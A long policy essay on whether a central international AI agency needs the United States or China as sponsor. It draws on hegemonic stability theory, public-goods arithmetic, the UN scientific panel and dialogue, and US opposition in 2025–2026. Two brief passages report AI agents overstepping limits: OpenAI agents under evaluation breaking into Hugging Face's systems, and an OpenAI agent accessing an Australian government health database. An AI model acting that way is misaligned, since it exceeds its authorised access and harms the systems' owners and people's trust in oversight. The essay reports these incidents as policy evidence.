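# Does a central international AI agency need a great power as its sponsor?

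## What a central AI agency would do and what a sponsor provides

Since about 2023, researchers and policymakers have called for international organizations to govern artificial intelligence (AI). Some of the proposed bodies would only study the technology. Others would set safety standards for the most capable systems, or inspect the data centers where companies train them. These tasks now fall to national regulators, the companies themselves, and a patchwork of summits, declarations and voluntary codes. Centralization means giving these tasks to one international organization with its own staff and mandate.

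A sponsor is a state, or a small group of states, that proposes the agency, pays a large share of its cost and uses its influence to bring other states in. A great power is a state with enough resources to shape or block international arrangements by itself. In AI, the great powers are the United States and China. They are also the frontier AI states, where companies develop the most capable models. Middle powers such as Canada, France, Norway, Japan, South Korea, India and Brazil have significant diplomatic, economic or technical influence but do not lead in frontier AI.

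The question became practical in 2025 and 2026, when the United States rejected centralized governance at the United Nations, China founded an AI organization by treaty, and a group of middle powers began its own push. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the breach combined a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it, in a real system rather than a laboratory. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security.

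That finding bears on a judgment by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, which declined to recommend an international AI agency in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). After consultations, it concluded that nobody had yet made the case for a body with verification and enforcement powers, and that states had little interest in an expensive new organization. But it named developments that might change its assessment, including the prospect of uncontrollable AI systems. One breach that people managed to stop does not settle whether an agency is needed, but it is the sort of evidence the Advisory Body wanted experts to watch for.

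### Six functions and their needs

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) listed eight functions that international bodies could perform, from supporting safety research to controlling the inputs of AI development. The Advisory Body listed seven and ranked them by institutional "hardness", from horizon-scanning at the soft end to compliance at the hard end. The two lists overlap substantially. Six functions matter most for sponsorship because they require such different things from states.

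| Function | What an agency would do | What it needs from states |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Review research and report on capabilities and risks | Money for a small secretariat, experts' time, access to evidence |
| Standards | Write rules for testing, securing and releasing AI systems | Technical staff, developers' knowledge, national laws that adopt the rules |
| Evaluation of models | Test individual models for dangerous capabilities | Access to models, computing power, specialist staff, power to compel disclosure |
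| Inspection | Check that states and companies keep their commitments | A treaty right to enter data centers, records of who holds AI chips, verification tools |
| Enforcement | Make violations costly | States willing to close markets, withhold technology or go to the UN Security Council |
| Distribution of benefits | Give poorer states access to models, computing power and training | Large funds, and developers willing to share |

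Assessment is the cheapest of these. The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments. Ho and colleagues note that one of its assessments took 234 scientists from 66 states and drew on 14,000 papers. This work requires no power over anyone, but it does require funding, which is unreliable. The Pacific news agency PINA reported that by June 2026 the IPCC had received 19 percent of its approved budget for the year. The IPCC had already frozen a vacant post to save money (IPCC 2026).

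Standards cost little to write, but they have no effect until governments or companies adopt them. In civil aviation, industry and government experts write the rules within the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), and states refuse flights from places that do not meet them. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989 to combat money laundering, has no treaty and relies on peer review and reputation. An AI agency would have less to build on. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that no prohibition in its dataset defines the capability level at which it takes effect. An agency would therefore have to negotiate such thresholds from scratch while models kept changing.

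For evaluation, the main difficulty is access. According to Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, regulators mostly lack the computing power to test frontier models independently, and depend on what developers report or volunteer. They cannot hire enough technical staff to match the industry or compel wholesale disclosure of training data and safety tests. Even the European Union's AI Office, which has legal authority, contracts METR, an independent evaluator, to support its methods for assessing loss-of-control risk. An international agency would be in a weaker position because the leading developers are overwhelmingly in the United States and China. A legal order to open their models would have to come from those two governments, unless other states found leverage of their own.

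Inspection requires a legal right that only states can grant, and Ho and colleagues describe several levels of monitoring. At the mildest, states report on themselves, as under the Paris Agreement on climate change. The FATF and ICAO go further and check whether governments have adopted the rules and, in some cases, whether they apply them. At the most intrusive, an agency would detect and inspect large data centers, roughly as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites. The IAEA has comprehensive safeguards agreements with 182 states. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains that the IAEA may turn to special inspections when its information, including from routine visits, is not enough.

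An AI inspector with the same rights would still lack adequate tools. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that international proposals depend on tools that do not yet exist at the necessary standard, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. The Advisory Body also doubted the nuclear comparison, because nuclear weapons are expensive to build and difficult to hide, while weaponized AI seems likely to be neither. Ho and colleagues were somewhat more hopeful, arguing that large projects may be easier to track because advanced models need so much computing power.

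The existing plans are detailed. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compared the verification and enforcement measures in eight proposals for international agreements, and a single source contained as many as a hundred. One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would create separate technical divisions for tracking chips, verifying their use and controlling research. It would centralize only the few functions its drafters think must be central.

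An agency would depend most on its members for enforcement. The IAEA can expose a violation, but it relies on the threat of Security Council action to back its findings. ICAO's rules have force because states control their own airspace. For AI, Ho and colleagues suggest that states could restrict imports of AI from countries the agency has not certified. All of these measures require states that are willing to accept some disadvantage themselves. The Advisory Body heard in its consultations that treaty obligations would have to come before any institution with such powers.

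Distributing benefits needs the most money, but an agency could also use those benefits to bargain with states, as the IAEA does when it offers members help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for accepting safeguards. For AI, the UN Secretary-General proposed a Global Fund with an initial target of $1–3 billion, according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. Voluntary contributions would provide its core funding, and it would help states with almost no AI capacity reach a basic level within two to four years. In February 2026, Guterres was still asking for the fund in *Call for a Global Fund on artificial intelligence*. Ho and colleagues also warn that a body that spreads powerful general-purpose models may spread dangerous ones, a problem that money does not solve.

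### What a sponsor supplies

Before an agency can do any of this, a sponsor has to write a draft that other governments can accept or amend. It also has to find the agency a host city and a legal home. It pays for the first years and lends staff until the agency can recruit its own. It offers rewards to states that join and puts pressure on those that stay out.

Some of these tasks are much harder than others. Spain, a middle power, co-facilitated the resolution that created the UN's scientific panel on AI and offered to host the panel's first in-person meeting, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Staff need not come from a state. The UN's weather and environment organizations provide the two senior posts in the IPCC's secretariat, according to an IPCC budget paper (IPCC, 2025). Governments also host the IPCC's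 meetings, make experts available and support its data center in kind (IPCC, 2025).

Rewards and pressure are harder to provide, because the sponsor must control something that other states want. Ho and colleagues mention access to advanced AI or computing power as a possible condition of membership, and they point out that cloud computing and the chip supply chain are located in a few countries. A state outside that group can draft a charter and offer a building, but it has much less to give a hesitant government or withhold from one that refuses.

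### Four claims about great powers

People who say that an AI agency needs a great power may mean any of four things. The first is that only a great power can found it, which a single organization founded by smaller states would refute. The second is that few states will join unless a great power does, which can be tested by counting members. The third is that even if smaller states can found the agency and attract members, it will not be effective without a great power, meaning it will not change what developers and governments do. The fourth is that it will not last without one, either because great powers provide the funding or because other states leave when they do.

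The answers may differ. Effectiveness in particular depends on what the agency does. A scientific assessment can be useful to any government that reads it, whoever paid for it. Inspectors who cannot enter the United States or China would miss most frontier AI development, however many countries had joined the agency. An organization may also have almost every country as a member and still be short of money, as the IPCC's budget suggests.

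Each claim also has to be clear about whether a great power is necessary, meaning the result cannot occur without one, or sufficient, meaning a great power can bring it about by itself. The difference shows in the Advisory Body's count of which states took part in seven AI governance initiatives from outside the UN: the AI principles of the OECD and of the G20, the drafting group for the Council of Europe's AI convention, a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, a G7 ministers' statement, and the declarations of the AI summits at Bletchley and Seoul. The United States took part in all seven, as did Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom. Yet 118 states took part in none, including 48 of the 54 in the UN's African Group and 44 of the 54 in its Asia and Pacific Group.

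The participation of a great power was therefore not sufficient for wide membership. We cannot determine from the count whether it was necessary, because the United States took part in every initiative in the sample. The evidence on sufficiency is also limited, because the G7 is small by design and taking part in an initiative involves much less than sponsoring one.

### The UN Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

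The Advisory Body wanted to close this gap with a scientific panel and a policy dialogue for all states. The UN General Assembly created both by consensus on 26 August 2025. Its resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), covers only non-military uses of AI.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any one country or employer. It synthesizes existing research in one annual report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and may add shorter briefs on particular themes. The resolution does not entitle the Panel to demand data from companies or governments, and it did not settle how the Panel would make its rules of procedure. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing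 countries in UN negotiations on AI, said governments adopted a vague text because they could not agree on fuller principles. Developing countries had wanted some channel for governments to guide the Panel, and richer states opposed any.

The Panel's preliminary report, issued on 1 July 2026, described a problem of timing, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Policymakers need evidence to act, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. Any assessment body in this field will face the same problem.

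The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society that lasts at most two days a year and alternates between Geneva and New York. Its two Co-Chairs produce a summary, but the Dialogue cannot make rules. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) reports that the first session, in July 2026, drew more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. Their statements differed on fundamental issues. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance grounded in human rights law, while the statement of the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for developing countries, did not mention human rights. Universal access to the technology looked like the theme most likely to produce commitments.

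Of the six functions, the UN has a body for scientific assessment and a place to discuss standards and benefits, but nothing for evaluation, inspection or enforcement. The meeting in Geneva also produced a plan to link existing governance initiatives, but Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) judged that this plan could not impose binding constraints on the United States or China. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) observed that including everyone makes the Dialogue legitimate but also makes agreement harder.

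Funding is uncertain for both bodies. The resolution requires the Secretary-General to support them within existing resources and invites voluntary contributions from states, companies and foundations. A journalist asked Guterres at a press conference how the United Nations would manage this when it was about to run out of cash, and he replied that there would be many ways to find funds.

The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will provide the Co-Chairs. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that the Co-Chairs have a harder task than their predecessors because they must negotiate "common understandings" on priority areas among governments that still disagree about what institutional form AI governance should take. The results will go to a General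 Assembly review in September 2027, which may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue.

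## The view that one leading state must bear the cost

The belief that an AI agency needs a great power behind it draws on hegemonic stability theory, an older argument from economics and international relations. The theory is that international order and its institutions depend on one dominant state, or hegemon, willing to bear their cost. The scholars who developed it were mostly Americans writing in the 1970s. Cohen (2008) explains in *International Political Economy* that the United States had dominated the world economy after the Second World War, but its lead now seemed to be shrinking, and scholars wanted to know whether the arrangements it had built would survive. The AI agency does not exist yet, so the problem is how to found one, and some of the best-known replies to the theory are less useful for that.

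### From free riders to a hegemon

The theory starts with public goods, which everyone can use whether or not they contributed, and which one person's use does not deplete. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that self-interested people will usually fail to provide such goods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* explains that if others have contributed too little, my share will not make up the difference, and if they have contributed enough, I get the good without contributing. Olson made exceptions for very small groups and for groups that can force or specially reward their members. Ostrom notes in *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms* that his argument soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

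Olson called a group privileged if one member gains so much from a public good that it will provide the good regardless of what the others do. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to AI in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. A great power might set and enforce safety standards mainly for its own benefit, which would make everyone else safer too. They add that great powers acting separately might also speed up the race between them, which would undo some of that benefit.

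Charles Kindleberger, an economic historian, applied Olson's reasoning to the Great Depression. He thought the world economy needed one country to keep its market open to goods nobody else would buy, to lend abroad when others stopped, and to rescue banks in a panic. Gilpin wrote in *The Political Economy of International Relations* (1987) that Britain had softened five financial crises between 1825 and 1907 by acting as lender of last resort. From 1929 to 1931, Kindleberger wrote in a passage quoted by the Independent Institute, a US research organization, Britain could not act as stabilizer "and the United States would not". In *The 1930s and the 1980s* (1988), however, he allowed that better economic knowledge, as well as American leadership, might explain why the aftermath of the Second World War went better than that of the First.

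According to Webb and Krasner's *Hegemonic stability theory*, the political scientists Robert Gilpin and Stephen Krasner accepted the public-goods argument but put more weight on power. In *State Power and the Structure of International Trade* (1976), Krasner argued that a large, advanced economy profits from open trade but can do without it more easily than its partners can. It can therefore threaten to close its market, and it can also offer access to that market, withhold grants, or undercut a weaker state's exports in third countries. Gilpin added two conditions. The dominant state must want an open economy, and the other major powers must share that interest, because it can encourage but not compel them.

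Applied to an AI agency, the argument has five premises:

1. Much of what an agency would produce, such as a lower risk of a serious AI accident, benefits states that pay nothing.
2. No world government can tax states, so they pay only if they choose to.
3. Most states gain too little to pay a large share, and each hopes that others will pay.
4. A dominant state gains enough to pay by itself, and it has the money, markets and technology to make others contribute and follow the rules.
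5. No group of smaller states can take its place.

If all five premises hold, the agency needs a dominant state as its sponsor. The argument depends mostly on the last premise, and some arithmetic helps show when that premise holds.

### A worked example

Suppose an agency costs 100 a year and either runs in full or does not exist. If state A gains 120 from it, A pays the whole 100 and is still 20 better off. A may resent that other states benefit for free, but it has no reason to close the agency.

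If A gains only 80 and state B gains 60, neither will pay the full cost of 100 alone, since A would lose 20 and B would lose 40. Together they gain 140, so both come out ahead if they split the cost so that A pays less than 80 and B less than 60. A and B form a k-group, the smallest group of states that gains from providing a shared good even if no one else contributes.

Finally, suppose A and B drop out and ten middle powers remain, each gaining 12. Eight would gain 96 together, which does not cover the cost. Nine would gain 108, so at least nine must agree, and each pays about 11.1 and keeps about 0.9.

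| Who might pay | Smallest group that gains | What each pays | What each keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gains 120 | A alone | 100 | 20 |
| A gains 80, B gains 60 | A and B | For example, A 57 and B 43 | A 23, B 17 |
| Ten states gain 12 each | Any nine | 11.1 | 0.9 |

The ten states together gain 120, as much as A gained by itself in the first case, but no single state gains enough to take charge of the agency.

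Spreading the gain also makes free riding harder to prevent. With two states, B knows that if it refuses, A will walk away and B will lose 60. With ten states paying 10 each, a state that stops paying saves 10 and still enjoys its 12, because the other nine do slightly better by carrying on than by closing the agency. Closing it to punish the defector would hurt them too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem for any k-group inside a larger population. Each of the ten would like to be the one that stays out, but if two do, the agency fails.

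Nine members gain only while the agency costs less than 108, so a budget overrun of 8 percent would eliminate their surplus. If sixty states gained 2 each, at least fifty-one would have to agree, and up to nine could safely stay out. The number of pairs of states that might have to bargain rises from 1 for two states to 45 for ten and 1,770 for sixty.

But a dominant state need not pay for everything. If A gains 80 and the ten smaller states gain 12 each, A could pay 70 and press the others into paying 3 each, and all eleven would still gain. *Beyond Benevolence and Coerciveness* credits the political scientist Duncan Snidal with distinguishing benevolent leadership, as when A pays for everyone, from coercive leadership, as when A makes the others pay. The sponsor of an AI agency would probably do some of both.

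A hegemon is less necessary for the cheapest functions. A small scientific secretariat costs so little that several rich states might each gain more from it than its entire budget. But low cost doesn't guarantee funding, because each state can still wait for another to pay. Governments have left the IPCC short of money, for example.

### Krasner's six periods

Krasner tested the theory on international trade from 1820 to the 1970s. He looked at tariffs, trade as a share of national income, and how much trade stayed within regional blocs. Three of his six periods fit the theory. Trade opened while Britain was rising (1820–1879), closed modestly as Britain declined (1880–1900), and opened again under American leadership (1945–1960).

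The other three periods did not fit. Trade grew from 1900 to 1913 although Britain was still losing ground. Between the world wars the United States had the strongest economy, yet it raised its tariffs in 1922 and again in 1930. After 1960 its lead narrowed without any clear return to protection. Keohane pointed out in *Problematic Lucidity* (1997) that only half of the cases supported the article's main proposition.

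The interwar years count against the idea that a dominant state is enough to produce an open trading system. Krasner was unsure whether the United States was large enough to lead, since its share of world trade was only 26 percent above its nearest rival's, while Britain's lead in the late nineteenth century had been about 100 percent. But he found that American policymakers hardly tried to lead. The other two periods that don't fit the theory suggest that an open system can last after its leader has passed its peak, but smaller states did not found the system in either period.

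Krasner did think that open trade without a leading state was possible in principle. He argued that in a world of many small, highly developed states, each would gain from open trade and none would have much to fear from it. He doubted only that they could agree on a currency everyone trusted. This concession from one of the theory's founders suggests that whether a leading state is needed depends on what the states are trying to provide.

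None of this is strong evidence about AI. Gilpin counted only two periods in history when a dominant power built a liberal world economy. He and Krasner were also explaining open trade, and founding an organization that reviews research or inspects data centers is a different task.

### Small groups and lasting institutions

Snidal disputed the last of the five premises in *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985). He argued that a few large states can cooperate without a hegemon, because each can see that the good depends on its own contribution. A hegemon's decline might even improve the outcome if former free riders began to contribute. In *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, Hovi and Rasch (1986) agreed that cooperation can survive such a decline, but they found Snidal's argument ill-founded and built a different model to support the conclusion.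 Bailin (2000), in *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony*, treated the G7 as a "group hegemon". She argued that such a group needs an institutional arrangement that shapes how its members behave, in addition to power and global interests.

Snidal's argument applies far better to A and B in the example than to the ten middle powers, because nine of the ten would have to join, which is hardly a small group. Real middle powers, however, are not equal. Suppose three of the ten gain 36 each and the other seven share the remaining 12. The total is still 120, but the three can now pay for the agency themselves, at about 33.3 each. The economist Scott Barrett argues more generally, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), that differences among countries make public goods easier to supply. A coalition without a great power should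 therefore look for a few members with an unusually large stake before seeking a long list of signatories.

The premise that the benefits are public is also open to question. *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups* (Gowa, 1989) lists it among the assumptions that critics of the theory had challenged. An AI agency could limit some benefits, such as training, computing power or certification, to its members. In the example, a tenth state that would lose the whole benefit by staying out would prefer to join, paying 10 for a net gain of 2. Trade penalties against outsiders also give states a reason to join. But a lower risk of runaway AI would benefit even states that did not pay.

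Stone, Slantchev and London (2008), in *Choosing How to Cooperate*, modeled how a leading state's dominance affects cooperation. In their model, the leader names a coalition and a level of effort, the other states decide whether to contribute, and the game repeats. A very large leader builds institutions and gathers a narrow coalition that contributes a lot. A smaller leader generally gathers a broader coalition, which contributes less. If this carries over to AI, a coalition led by middle powers could attract many members for a modest program but would struggle to get them to accept intrusive inspections. The model always includes a largest state that moves first, so it covers weak leadership but not the absence of a leader.

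Keohane replied in *After Hegemony* (1984) that states deal with each other repeatedly, so one that cheats today may lose cooperation tomorrow, and that institutions make cheating easier to notice. As Stone and colleagues read him, the institutions are themselves the public good that the hegemon provides for free, and they make later cooperation possible. This argument addresses how cooperation survives but does not explain how an agency could begin without a dominant state. Keohane himself had written in *The demand for international regimes* (1982) that relatively large actors have stronger incentives both to supply shared goods and to organize their supply.

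Repetition also helps less when each member gains little. If all ten middle powers pay 10 a year, a state that skips one payment saves 10. If the others responded by closing the agency, that state would lose a net benefit of 2 a year, so its losses would take five years to cancel out the saving. A government facing an election might skip the payment anyway.

Defenders of the theory largely granted that institutions can outlive their founder. Kindleberger, whom Gilpin quotes, thought a set of international rules was easier to maintain than to establish. He noted that states took eighty years to create a working World Health Organization, although every country clearly gained from controlling disease. But he also wrote that such arrangements tend to decay without attention and money, and that they need a leader most in a crisis. Gilpin saw this in the trade and monetary rules of the nineteenth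 century, which survived long after Britain began to decline. States revived them after the First World War, but the panic of 1929 and quarrels among the great powers then destroyed them.

Eighty years is a long time for a technology that changes every few months, but the case shows that states can eventually found an organization when the benefits are obvious. Some critics went further and argued that a dominant state has the strongest incentive to exploit weaker ones. According to Stone and colleagues, Gowa answered that a dominant state could be restrained by concern for its long-run reputation. Stone and colleagues judged the theory as a whole to be "rather thoroughly discredited" and found little empirical support for it. The arithmetic still shows that an agency is easier to found when one state, or a few, gain much of the benefit, and I would put more weight on that than on the failure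 of the general law.

### When paying more does not help

So far every contribution has been money, and one state's money is as good as another's. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, showed that many public goods do not fit economists' usual assumption that supply equals the sum of all contributions. If state *i* contributes *x*ᵢ, the amount everyone gets, *X*, is the sum of all the *x*ᵢ for an ordinary good, the largest single contribution (max *x*ᵢ) for a best-shot good, and the smallest (min *x*ᵢ) for a weakest-link good.

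Suppose three states contribute 8, 5 and 1. The ordinary good reaches 14, the best-shot good 8 and the weakest-link good 1. If the second state raises its contribution from 5 to 9, the ordinary good rises to 18 and the best-shot good to 9, but the weakest-link good stays at 1. With a weakest-link good, as Hirshleifer pointed out, each member has a veto over the total.

Barrett built *Why Cooperate?* (2007) around similar distinctions. One country or a few can supply goods that need a single best effort, while weakest-link goods depend on the states that do least. Disease eradication is the standard example of a weakest-link good, because a virus that survives in one country can spread back to the others. The International Task Force on Global Public Goods observed that the world may have eradicated smallpox only because Sudan's long civil war paused. The World Health Organization led the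 campaign but had neither the means nor the authority to intervene in the war.

Blomquist and colleagues apply the same types to AI safety. A breakthrough in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system behaves as intended, would be a best-shot good that everyone could use. Basic safeguards wherever companies develop or deploy AI are a weakest-link good. Work on standards needs a combined effort with broad participation, partly because developers might otherwise move to countries with looser rules.

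The six functions of an AI agency do not all fall neatly into one type, and several combine two:

| Function | How contributions combine | What a coalition without a frontier AI state could do |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Best-shot | Pay for it and publish it |
| Standards | Best-shot to write, weakest-link to apply worldwide | Write them and apply them at home |
| Evaluation of models | Best-shot for test methods, but the host state controls access | Develop methods and test models it can reach |
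| Inspection | Weakest-link | Inspect data centers on its own territory |
| Enforcement | Mostly the sum of members' markets and technology | Apply pressure in proportion to what it controls |
| Distribution of benefits | Mostly the sum of money and technology | Fund training and computing power |

Assessment is the easiest case. Once experts have written a report like the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, any government can read it, and a second one of the same quality would add little. Middle powers can fund such work without anyone's permission, although they would still want evidence from the leading developers.

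Limits on dangerous development are the hardest case. Ten middle powers and one frontier AI state might all apply strict safeguards while the other frontier AI state lets its developers do as they like. If the danger is a system that could cause harm worldwide, the middle powers cannot make up for the missing safeguards by doubling their contributions to the agency.

Money can sometimes fix a weak link. Rich countries can pay for vaccines in countries that cannot afford them, and the same approach might work for a government that wants to supervise AI but lacks trained staff. A frontier AI state can also be a weak link, but it can already afford safeguards. If it refuses them, the likely reason is that it fears falling behind a rival. Blomquist and colleagues describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state would be better off if both put safety first but neither wants to do so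 alone.

Proposals for AI governance often include both kinds of good. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends shared testing platforms, benchmark datasets and risk assessment tools, as well as regular updates and mutual recognition of rules to close the gaps between national standards. A few willing countries could build the testing tools and give them to everyone, but the gaps would close only when the states with the loosest rules changed them.

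The weakest-link description is too strict in one respect. If only one of two frontier AI states restrains its developers, the world may still be somewhat safer, because fewer companies are taking the risk. Economists call this a weaker-link good, meaning that the smallest contribution matters most but larger ones still add something. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) found that suitable institutions can increase cooperation on such goods without outside enforcement, leaving some states better off and none worse off. An agency that let each side see the other's safeguards might therefore be useful before every frontier AI state had accepted full limits.

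Weakest links are also a problem for the view that one leading state is enough. If the United States or China paid an agency's entire budget and opened all its own data centers to inspectors, the agency would still have no right to enter the other's data centers. Gilpin argued that a hegemon could encourage other powerful states to follow the rules of an open economy but could not compel them, and he was writing about trade, where a few holdouts do much less damage than in AI.

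## Why the United States refuses, and what its refusal blocks

According to hegemonic stability theory, an international institution needs a dominant state that both wants it and can pay for it. The United States could pay for an AI agency, and in 2024 it led the UN's first steps on AI. Since 2025 it has opposed most of what followed, including a scientific panel that has no power over anyone.

### From leading to refusing

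In March 2024 the United States introduced the General Assembly's first resolution on AI. The American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, wanted to "build international consensus on a shared approach," according to an Associated Press caption in the Dumas Clarion (2024). The resolution was not binding and created no organization. That December the United States presided over the Security Council, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired a meeting on AI that the United Nations listed as a signature event of the American presidency. In *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, the British ambassador, Kariuki, thanked the Americans for their leadership in AI governance.

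The second Trump administration moved in stages toward openly rejecting global AI governance. In February 2025 it declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, although officials did not yet reject global governance outright, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. In August it let the General Assembly create the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue by consensus. On 24 September 2025, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Klare 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*).

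American votes then followed the speech.

| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstained | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | First General Assembly resolution on AI | Adopted without a vote | – | – | Lead sponsor |
| November 2025 | First Committee resolution on military AI | 166 | 5 | 5 | No |
| November 2025 | First Committee resolution on AI in nuclear command systems | 115 | 8 | 44 | No |
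| February 2026 | Appointment of the Scientific Panel | 117 | 2 | 2 | No |

The First Committee handles disarmament and security for the UN General Assembly. Its resolution on military AI did little more than encourage discussion and authorize a three-day meeting of states in 2026. The United States had supported a similar text in 2024 but voted against this one, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The US delegation objected that the text risked starting down a path toward "a global governance regime" (Klare 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

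In February 2026 only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against the Panel's members, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Another 72 of the Assembly's 193 members cast no vote, so the result is stronger evidence of American isolation than of universal enthusiasm. The same month, at the AI summit in New Delhi, Kratsios repeated that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

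On 25 June 2026 the administration offered an alternative at a summit of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative of countries in the AI supply chain. Its Declaration on AI Opportunity calls for governments to treat AI mainly as a source of growth. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that more than 20 countries supported the initiative. At the summit, Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau dismissed the "myth of AI global governance" at the UN and in the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China founded by treaty three weeks later.

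On 22 September 2026, Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme of control" for AI (Hendrix, 2026, *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*). The next day, Kratsios told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, 2026, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*). The US position still leaves room for talks, and the same week Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for discussing serious AI incidents.

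### What the G20 has decided

The United States chairs the G20 in 2026, which gives it a lot of influence over what the group discusses. In 2025, when South Africa was chair, the chair's statement from the G20's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation for Sustainable Development* stressed the importance of global AI governance. By July 2026 the United States had hollowed out the group's agenda, according to sources cited in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026). On 1 September, as ministers gathered in North Carolina, a White House official said that the United States would press members not to establish new AI oversight bodies. Canada planned to argue for a balance between innovation and safety, according to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026).

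The ministers reached consensus the next day, but the text they agreed on is weaker than reports suggest. According to a Bloomberg report in The Star, *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026), the new Carolina Principles call on countries to avoid creating regulatory bodies for AI. The G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) contains no such clause. Ministers ask members to "preserve national sovereignty" when they govern emerging technologies, but leave room for them to join international discussions. They prefer existing sector rules "where appropriate", want new regulation only where those rules leave gaps, and support voluntary international cooperation. The G20's separate ministerial statement (2026) repeats the sentence on sovereignty and acknowledges the group's earlier AI principles.

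The United States therefore got wording it can quote against an agency, but no one promised not to build one. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the outcome "a historic moment of unity" in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). He also said that getting every member to agree took an enormous amount of work, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026), which may explain the mild wording. China evidently did not read the principles as ruling out a leading role for the UN. It agreed to the text while its vice commerce minister was telling the same meeting that the UN should be the main channel for AI standards, as Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026) reported.

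The principles are not binding, and the leaders have not yet adopted them. Their summit is due in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, according to Kommersant's *На пути к саммиту G20 все идет по плану* (2026). On 4 December a Russian ambassador said there were still disagreements over parts of the draft declaration, according to RIA Novosti's *При обсуждении декларации G20 есть разногласия, отметили в МИД* (2026). The leaders could still add the clause that the ministers left out. The United Kingdom will also hold the G20 presidency, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, has promised to make AI central to it.

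### The American case and its critics

The administration's first argument is about sovereignty. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) said that governance must be local because it has to serve particular people. He described international efforts as either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of "national self-determination". This raises a serious democratic concern, because voters can remove a government that writes bad rules but not the staff of an international agency.

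However, local rules do little against a system that someone else built and tested abroad. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database, and Australia had no authority over how the company ran its agents in the United States. After the G20 meeting Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice president for technology, said that attacks by rogue models would require governments to coordinate closely. In the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who now co-chairs the UN's Panel, had warned governments not to cede their sovereignty to AI companies. Governments can lose sovereignty in this way even without an international agency.

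Kratsios also argued that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies from competition and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. He compared AI to nuclear power, a source of abundance that fearful governments left unused for decades. At the G20 meeting, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, similarly urged governments to regulate actual harm and leave hypothetical harm alone. The White House and its allies have some support from other governments, although *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) described them as isolated in wanting no ground rules. Argentina's president told the General Assembly that state control over AI gives governments the power to limit what others may create, and Nigeria's vice president refused to surrender his country's technological future "to paranoia".

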